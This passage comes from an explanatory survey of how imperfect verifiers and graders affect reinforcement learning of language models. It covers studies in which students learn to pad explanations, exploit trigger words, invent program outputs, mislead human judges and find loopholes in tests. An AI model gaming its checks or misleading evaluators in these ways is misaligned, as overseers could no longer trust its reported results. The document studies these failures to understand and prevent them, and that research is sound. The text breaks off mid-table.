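*J* is the rate at which correct answers pass minus the rate at which wrong answers pass. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, *J* is also the average reward for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Under GRPO, the average difference in advantage is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If *J* is positive, training moves the model towards correct answers. If it is zero, the model drifts, on average towards neither correct nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

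In this model, errors change the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, as long as *J* stays positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The student with a 2% solve rate has a *J* of 0.95, so training should work well even though most of its first passing answers are wrong. When the researchers added artificial errors to the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

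Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much random error in test results a model can tolerate during training in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers, drawing the errors afresh each time. Without errors, the model averaged 0.890 on separate tasks. With 5 to 20% of groups reversed, its score stayed within one point of that. The score was two points lower than without errors at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

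Reversing all the results in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. When 20% of groups are reversed, 80% push the student the right way and 20% push it the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers seemed to do more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups, but only two runs in that comparison had individual errors.

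Plesner and colleagues do not claim that this tolerance extends to persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with judge models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, smaller than the student, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave rose. This looks like overoptimization, but they did only one run per judge, and the judges scored different problems from those used to measure the true score.

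Egashira and colleagues studied systematic checker errors by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with a correct checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to that checker. No problem appeared twice in a run, so memorized answers cannot explain the failures.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
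|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Passes answers close to the correct number | Accuracy levels off early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off early |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

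Systematic false rejects did less damage because the student could avoid them and still solve the problem. When the checker failed every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. Students that started with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while students rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this connection by averaging the advantages, under the correct checker, of the untrained student's answers that contained a trigger phrase. Phrases that were common at the start of training and had a negative average led to collapse. Common phrases with a positive average made accuracy level off. Rare phrases with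 a negative average tended to disappear before they had much effect.

The "python" result also shows a limit of the threshold for random errors. That checker never failed a correct answer, so *J* could not be negative, yet accuracy collapsed. The threshold assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here answers containing the trigger always passed while real attempts at the problem sometimes failed, so training favoured the trigger.

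The initial error rate was a poor guide for the same reason. One checker accepted numbers within a certain distance above or below the correct answer. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass but lowered accuracy, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught students to aim too high or too low.

Using the correct checker at every tenth step largely restored accuracy where it had levelled off. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, students usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. All of these checker errors were artificial, and real checkers may have several that interact. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, the false accepts were persistent but natural, and performance on unseen tasks did not measurably drop.

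### An experiment with an exact true score

In most of these studies, the true score comes from larger test suites or stronger models, which have errors of their own. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true score can be computed exactly. An access policy decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for each one.

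The student sees a request, the policy and its decision, and writes a short explanation. The explanation should name only the features that led to the decision. To find those features, the program looks for every minimal set of features that determines the decision regardless of the others. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to one of these sets, and recall is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation cites. The true score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

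One of the imperfect checkers, the sufficiency checker, considers only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Suppose a policy blocks a request because the user is an intern and the destination is a public website, and this is the only minimal set:

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and destination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
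| Role only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | below 1 |
| All ten | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Citing everything guarantees a perfect sufficiency score, so the checker does not discourage padding.

Arunkumar and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations, which gave it a true score of 0.731 on policies outside the training set. They then trained it for 150 steps with each checker. In the table, selection error is the chance that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. A positive average error means the checker scores explanations too highly on average. Two figures in the last column come from separate runs.

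| Checker | Selection error | Average error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
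| One policy rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of features the student cited per explanation rose from about six to 7.5, and it reached 8.6 in the second run. The checker gave a perfect score to one late explanation that cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding. The recall-only checker also ignores irrelevant features, and its student learned to pad too, with a reported score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

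The outcome-only checker rewarded any explanation that stated the right decision. The student already did this almost every time, so whole groups received identical rewards and 137 of the 150 steps gave it no training signal. The true score fell slightly while the reported score stayed at 1.

The noisy checkers randomly changed which features they counted as cited. A 15% error rate lowered the true score much more than similar rates did in the MBPP experiment, but the errors applied to each of ten features separately, so the checker made at least one error on about 80% of explanations. The training method also mattered. Under an earlier recipe that did not cap the size of updates, the student trained with 15% errors fell to a score of 0.083. One student trained on the exact score also fell, to 0.401, so a collapse does not prove that the student gamed its checker.

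### What an audit before training can predict

Selection error and average error can be measured without training a student. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations whose citations were known to be accurate, incomplete or padded, then compared each checker's scores with the exact scores. In the main runs, checkers with selection errors below 0.1 did little harm. The checker with a missing rule scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO depends on rankings within a group.

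The researchers also fitted a formula in which the loss of true score is proportional to the selection error times the share of training steps that taught the student anything. For the same value of that product, checkers that scored too high lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as those that scored too low. They did not necessarily lower it more per run. The sufficiency checker and the 15% noisy checker had similar selection errors, and both lowered the true score by about 0.2 compared with exact training, but the sufficiency runs did so with fewer informative steps. The fit was partly retrospective because the researchers computed its audit figures after the first runs had finished.

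They then repeated the experiment with different training software, two models and several other changes to the set-up. Students trained with the sufficiency checker always cited more features than those trained on the exact score, and had lower true scores in all ten comparisons. In seven of these, the difference in true scores was more than twice its standard error. Checkers that scored too highly again did more damage under the formula, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

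The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from the sufficiency checker averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Neither the number of trainable parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. The student's starting ability mattered in one case, Phi-3.5-mini, where longer initial fine-tuning raised the damage from 0.017, which was within the noise, to 0.087. Longer reinforcement learning from the weaker start produced no measurable damage, even though the student cited more and more features.

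A final test used 14 real access policies. The audit again found that the outcome-only checker ranked explanations no better than chance and that the sufficiency checker gave scores that were too high. Real decisions usually depended on only one or two features, and the untrained student already scored 0.759, so it learned nothing from many training steps. No checker caused a loss distinguishable from zero.

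The student that had learned to pad on the artificial policies also padded on real ones. It had the highest average true score of the six models compared, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. The real policies had at most ten features and often far fewer, so citing nearly all of them lowered precision only slightly and ensured high recall. The padding showed in its recall of 0.965 and precision of 0.702.

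## What it means for a student to outpace its checker

Even small students can game step graders at least as large as themselves, but developers worry that better students will outpace weak checkers even further. Outpacing a checker could mean three things.

| Kind of outpacing | What it means |
|---|---|
| Better solving | The student solves tasks that the checker's maker cannot |
| Outdated error rate | The checker makes more mistakes on this student's work than on the work its maker tested it on |
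| Unforeseen false accepts | The student can find wrong work that passes and that the maker did not think of |

### How each can happen alone

In factoring, a student might outpace its overseers only at solving problems. It might factor a number that they could not, but they could still reject every wrong answer.

A checker's measured error rate can become outdated even if its maker understands the task perfectly. Suppose the maker of the three tests for duplicates tries them on an older model's programs, and they catch 95% of the wrong ones. The maker knows that a program that compares only neighbouring items would pass, but doesn't add a test for it because the older model almost never writes one. If half of a new student's wrong programs compare only neighbours, the tests will miss at least half of its errors. The maker foresaw this mistake, and the student may still be the worse programmer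 of the two.

Suppose a poor programmer, once in a million attempts, writes a program that returns only the first and last numbers of the list. The tests' maker never imagined this program, and it passes. It is so rare that it hardly changes the tests' overall error rate. But training can make it common, and then the measured error rate is outdated too. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that developers measure a verifier's accuracy before any robot has trained against it, and that the figure stops holding once training begins.

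### Errors that are harder to catch

A checker's measured error rate can become outdated when the student changes, even without any training against the checker. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions. Most judges reliably recognised correct solutions, but their ability to catch errors depended heavily on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

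The comparison used only problems where every model made at least one mistake, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain the drop. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the drop, because they would account for a larger share of a strong model's few apparent errors.

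If a judge accepts every correct solution but the share of wrong solutions it rejects drops from 68% to 17%, the earlier formula implies that a student would have to raise its solve rate from 50% to about 72% to keep the same share of accepted answers correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in human judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems that had an average of 34 tests each, but rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. Ten university students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. Training barely changed how often the model's programs were correct, but the students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs it wrote after training, compared with 29.6% of those it wrote before.

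After training, the model's wrong programs were less readable, and some passed all three to five tests that a human judge wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. The model had never trained on these judges' verdicts, so what it learned from training on two easy tests also worked on people who check programs in a similar way. Models trained on the true score misled people far less often.

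Wen and colleagues also reported two experiments on questions about long stories, in which approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%. These results are much less reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The learned grader was never given the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

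Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the two experiments and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no gaming. They also saw none when they restored the faults with the newer model, so the faults may not fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human judging. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, since it cut off about a third of the task descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

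### The argument that better students game more

The argument has four premises:

- The checker passes some wrong work.
- A more capable student is more likely to find that work.
- Passing wrong work earns the student more than honest attempts do.
- Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and the checker stays the same.

If all four premises hold, gaming should increase with capability. The evidence so far supports the first and last, but the other two are less certain.

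Some evidence suggests that finding wrong work that the checker will accept takes ability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word-guessing game in the agent's file system at six levels of difficulty. The five models used it less often as it became harder to find. Two of them used it every time at the easiest level and never at the others.

Training on a flawed checker may also teach a student to find its flaws. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with deliberate loopholes. Before it regularly gamed the tests, the model got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and finally at identifying the flaws in the tests. Its score on the flawed tests reached 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked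 at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

Rewarding the model for its true score suppressed the gaming, but the model could still identify loopholes when asked, and it quickly resumed gaming when the flawed tests returned. A student may therefore be able to find unforeseen false accepts even when it isn't using them.

Whether gaming earns more reward than honest work depends on how well the student can do the task. In the Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues found that two students began cheating when their true scores levelled off. This fits that claim, since honest attempts had stopped increasing their reward. In two other students, the true score dropped as cheating began, but the drop could be an effect of the cheating rather than its cause.

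### Sudden changes in small networks

Much of the early evidence that gaming increases with capability came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained small neural networks in simulations. In one, the network controlled cars joining a highway. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed.

Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway went faster. This raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

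Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations and varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the rewards, larger networks had lower true scores. In four of those five, the true score dropped suddenly at a certain size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. In most cases the flawed reward and the true score were positively correlated, so a checker that usually agrees with the truth can still fail.

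Larger networks did not always do worse. In a flying game that rewarded staying alive without shooting, they flew more skilfully and also earned more points, the true score. With another reward in the same game, longer training lowered the true score but larger network size did not, so size and training time are not interchangeable measures of capability.

### Why better students may game less

A student that can solve a task has less to gain from gaming it. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of gaming in coding tasks, Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less as they solved more tasks. This fits the SpecBench results, where Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger agents, although even the strongest agents still had a gap.

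The example below shows how either effect can outweigh the other. In it, the checker passes every correct answer and every gamed one. The figures are for students before training.

| Tasks | Student | Correct answers | Gamed answers | Gamed share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Smaller | 8% | 12% | 60% |
| Ordinary | Larger | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Very hard | Smaller | 4% | 1% | 20% |
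| Very hard | Larger | 6% | 9% | 60% |

The larger student is better than the smaller one at both solving and gaming, on ordinary tasks and very hard ones. On ordinary tasks, solving improves more with size than gaming does, so gaming accounts for a smaller share of the larger student's passes than of the smaller student's. On very hard tasks, gaming improves more, and the larger student's share is higher.

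Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for what training does next. If *q* is the gamed share of passes, it grows when:

(*h* − *c*) · (*c* − *f*) + *q* × |*h* − *c*|² > 0

Here *h*, *c* and *f* are the directions of change in the student's parameters that make gamed, correct and failing answers more likely. The first term shows whether a change that favours correct over failing answers also favours gamed over correct ones. The second term, which is never negative, represents the extra reinforcement that gamed answers receive as they become a larger share of the passes.

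In the simplest student, each of the three kinds of answer has its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2*q*, so the gamed share grows if it starts above one half. Both kinds of passing answer earn the same reward, but training strengthens the more frequent kind more. In the example, training would increase the gamed share for the smaller student on ordinary tasks and for the larger student on very hard ones.

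Real models share parameters between answers, which can change the threshold. In a simulation with shared parameters, Moya and colleagues found that correctness rose when the gamed share started at 0.1. When the gamed share started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. They first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and answers copied from the prompt. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

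The theory assumes that the checker never rejects correct work, and the language model started with far more gaming than most students would. Still, the theory explains why capability alone doesn't determine the outcome. A more capable student could start with a higher or lower gamed share, depending on the tasks and the checker.

### Weak and strong graders with the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak grader with a strong one. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. For a question about a baby's fever, one criterion might be that the answer recommends seeing a doctor and gives the temperature at which to do so. The grader, a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

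The main student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers trained with GRPO on medical and science questions. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings identical. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

To measure gaming, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training grader accepted it at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one.

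exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The rate covers only credits gained since the last checkpoint, so it leaves out wrong credits the student was already receiving.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
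|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates can make the grader seem less accurate than it is overall. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. Some new credits come from chance changes in the grader's verdict, and many of those may be mistakes. As the student's real progress slows, chance changes could make up more of the new credits, so the exploitation rate could rise even if the student were not getting better at fooling the grader.

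Other results suggest that the weak grader did reward false progress. The scores it gave kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the student trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The student trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model classify 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit. In 36.0% of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as recommending a doctor's visit without giving a temperature. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one wrongly gave credit about seven times as often.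 The student seems to have produced more of the errors that the graders already missed, without finding new kinds. An earlier estimate of the graders' error rate would then be outdated, but few of the false accepts would be unforeseen.

### A measure that needs no outside grader

The exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the student's own probabilities. The student writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers with and without the rubric:

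gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the student has learned to answer much as it would if it could see the rubric.

With the weak grader, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of training, then levelled off or widened, while with the strong grader it kept closing. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when to stop training with the weak grader.

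The measure depends on the student writing good answers when it sees the rubric. In the weak-grader runs, the panel's scores for those answers stayed high throughout. Longer answers don't explain the result, because length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. However, the gap indicates only when the student has stopped improving, not which criteria the grader credited wrongly.

### Whether the grader matters more than the student's size

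Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak grader and students of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three sizes, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel gave the larger students higher scores, so they did more good work, but a similar share of their new credits was wrong. This resembles the earlier finding that larger and smaller students overoptimized learned reward models at about the same point.

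In this study, changing the grader had a much larger effect than changing the student's size. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers used the strong grader to train only the 7-billion-parameter student, and a larger student might have gamed it more. All the students came from one model family, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

The panel is also an imperfect reference. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the 15 to 21% of new medical credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

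A larger grader can be weaker than a smaller one. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight learned graders on pairs of good and gamed answers, in which one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 to 8 billion. The kind of mistake a checker makes also matters. When Arunkumar and colleagues held the student fixed at 4 billion parameters, some checkers did far more damage than others, and their error rates did not fully explain the difference.

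Comparisons between released models are weak evidence about the effect of size because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning. The further training is therefore a more likely explanation for the difference than size.

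A stronger checker may also help less when the student is already strong. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering strong students' answers with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by at most about ten points. Both checkers missed many of the students' errors, so using the stronger one made little difference.

Even an accurate grader cannot correct a rubric that leaves things out. With the medical rubrics, the panel preferred the answers from the student trained with the strong grader over the untrained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

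## Whether supervision by tools fails differently from supervision by labels

Developers who distrust learned graders can turn to tools instead, as DeepSeek did for R1's reasoning tasks. The duplicates task illustrates why the two might fail differently. A small model could mark a fixed collection of programs right or wrong, and a larger model could learn from the marks. Alternatively, the larger model could write its own programs and earn a reward whenever one passes the three tests. The argument that these methods fail differently goes like this:

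1. The small model makes its mistakes before the larger model has done anything, so the larger model cannot influence them.
2. The larger model may fail to copy those mistakes, because it already knows something about correct programs.
3. The tests grade whatever the student writes, so any wrong program that passes will earn a reward once the student can produce it.
4. The mistakes of tests are narrow and repeatable, and anyone can look for them by reading the tests. A learned grader's mistakes are broad and hard to locate.

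On this view, weak labels mostly leave a student's ability unused, while a student trained with weak tools learns to game them. Gaming is the worse failure, but flaws in the tools are easier to find than flaws in the labels.

### Two comparisons in one argument

The main objection is that the argument mixes two comparisons. One is between verdicts learned from labels and verdicts computed by a tool. The other is between applying a checker once to fixed data and applying it repeatedly to the student's own work. Steps 1 to 3 depend only on the second comparison. A learned grader can also score a student's answers throughout training, and developers can run tests once on a fixed collection of programs and fine-tune the student on those that pass.

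The table below gives an experiment for each combination. Both tool experiments come from Countdown-Code, where the same tests first filtered the fine-tuning data and then supplied the reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the experiment that uses a learned grader repeatedly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier as part of the checker.

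| | Verdicts learned from labels | Verdicts computed by a tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Applied once to fixed data** | Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It copied some errors but typically recovered about half of the performance gap. | Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned students on solutions that had passed the tests, 1.2% of which were cheats. The students still cheated almost never. |
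| **Applied repeatedly to the student's own work** | Huang and colleagues rewarded a student for answers that a trained verifier accepted. It learned to submit single symbols and gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed. | Khalifa and colleagues then rewarded the same students for passing the same tests. Two of them ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. |

The serious gaming is in the bottom row of both columns. The comparison is better controlled in the tool column, because the students and the tests stayed the same. But the students were fine-tuned first, which made the later cheating more likely, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at either stage. In the label column, the two experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from repeated grading.

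### Labels that respond to the student

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, the small model made its errors before the strong model was trained, because it labelled a fixed set of examples. Other methods use the weak model during training. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the student answers a question several times and a weak model comments on each answer. A frozen copy of the student reads the comment, and the student learns to answer as the copy would. Since the comments are about the student's latest answers, the critic's mistakes can change as the student changes.

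Developers can also collect labels in advance and use them to grade new work. *SwS* (2025) continued the reinforcement learning of a Qwen2.5-7B student on problems with reference answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a generally weaker model. The researchers removed problems on which the two models consistently disagreed, and the student improved by training on the rest. An answer key limits what a student can gain from the supervisor's errors, because each wrong entry rewards only one wrong answer, while a learned grader may accept any number of them.

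Alongside their language tasks, Burns and colleagues had a weak model label which of two ChatGPT responses was better, then trained stronger models on the labels to predict such preferences. The stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%. Developers build graders like these to train other models, but Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. They left open whether a grader trained on weak labels would stay accurate when a student optimised against it.

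In that case, the grader's errors would change even though the labels stayed fixed, because the grader would have to judge answers unlike any in its training data. Gao and colleagues also trained their graders on a fixed set of labels, and students still overoptimized against the graders.

### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student agreed with its supervisor. Suppose a small model marks 100 programs as right or wrong and gets 60 of the marks right. The larger model trained on its marks might do as follows on those programs:

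| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor is right (60 programs) | 54, all right | 6, all wrong |
| Supervisor is wrong (40 programs) | 22, all wrong | 18, all right |

The student is right on 72 programs and agrees with the supervisor on 76. A perfect student would agree on 60, so agreement above 60 means the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. In every kind of task they tried, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

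When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels. It seemed to learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding that point required correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. Copying also seems to have hurt the students' performance. Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student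 copied fewer errors.

How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on how predictable those errors are. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. In another, they made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

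Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this. They consider students that learn linearly, such as a linear layer on top of a fixed representation. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the simplest case:

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

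student's error = representable part + error the student would make with correct labels

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It beats its supervisor only if the error it filters out is larger than the error it would make if trained on correct labels.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6. These figures would fit a supervisor that makes two kinds of error, which add 4 and 1 to its total, and a student that would have an error of 2 if trained on correct labels. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller kind, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its supervisor's, if it can represent only the larger kind.

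Li and Cai also prove that developers cannot generally tell from unlabelled data whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. They describe two situations that developers could not tell apart without at least some correct labels. In one, the student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. The theory does not cover full fine-tuning of a language model, and all the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

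These results support the claim that a student may fail to copy its supervisor's errors, but only for errors the student can't easily predict. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments showed a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where random errors did much less harm than some systematic ones.

The two methods differ more in how bad the outcome can get. A student that copied every label perfectly would be as accurate as its supervisor on similar questions. Repeated grading guarantees no minimum accuracy, as the collapse of the arithmetic students rewarded for writing "python" showed.

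### Errors that the supervisor and student share

Labels can also teach a student something it did not know. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this by measuring how similar two models' answers are:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance is necessary because two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is the excess agreement (0.09) divided by the largest possible excess (0.18), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

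Goel and colleagues trained student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisor models with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that relationship reflects the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, because the correlation was only −0.35 after the researchers controlled for it.

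They also trained copies of the students on correct labels, to see which questions a student could answer with full supervision:

| Questions | Accuracy of the weakly supervised student |
|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, fully supervised student right | 71.9% |
| Supervisor right, fully supervised student wrong | 42.2% |

On questions that the student could have answered with full supervision, it avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes. It also got many questions right that the fully supervised student got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. These supervisors had trained on the tasks beforehand and were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the students were at the start. A supervisor that knows less than its student on every topic would have no such knowledge to pass on.

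Similarity also affects learned judges that grade new work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

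A judge that shares a student's misconceptions will accept the errors that follow from them, and a student that is graded repeatedly could exploit this. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But they compared models of similar capability from different developers, so the trend does not show that weak checkers and strong students increasingly share errors.

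### What repeated grading rewards

A checker's error rate can rise during training when it grades the student's own work. In a study by Egashira and colleagues, one arithmetic checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct number. By about step 50, the student had learned to write answers in the accepted range, so nearly all of its wrong answers passed. Labels produced once by the same checker would have kept their original error rate.

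Huang and colleagues saw a similar change with a learned verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared three checkers. One used handwritten rules to check the student's final answer against the correct one. The other two used the same rules, then had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. The table gives each student's average accuracy on six benchmarks at its best point in training.

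| Checker | Best accuracy | Gaming detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% | No |
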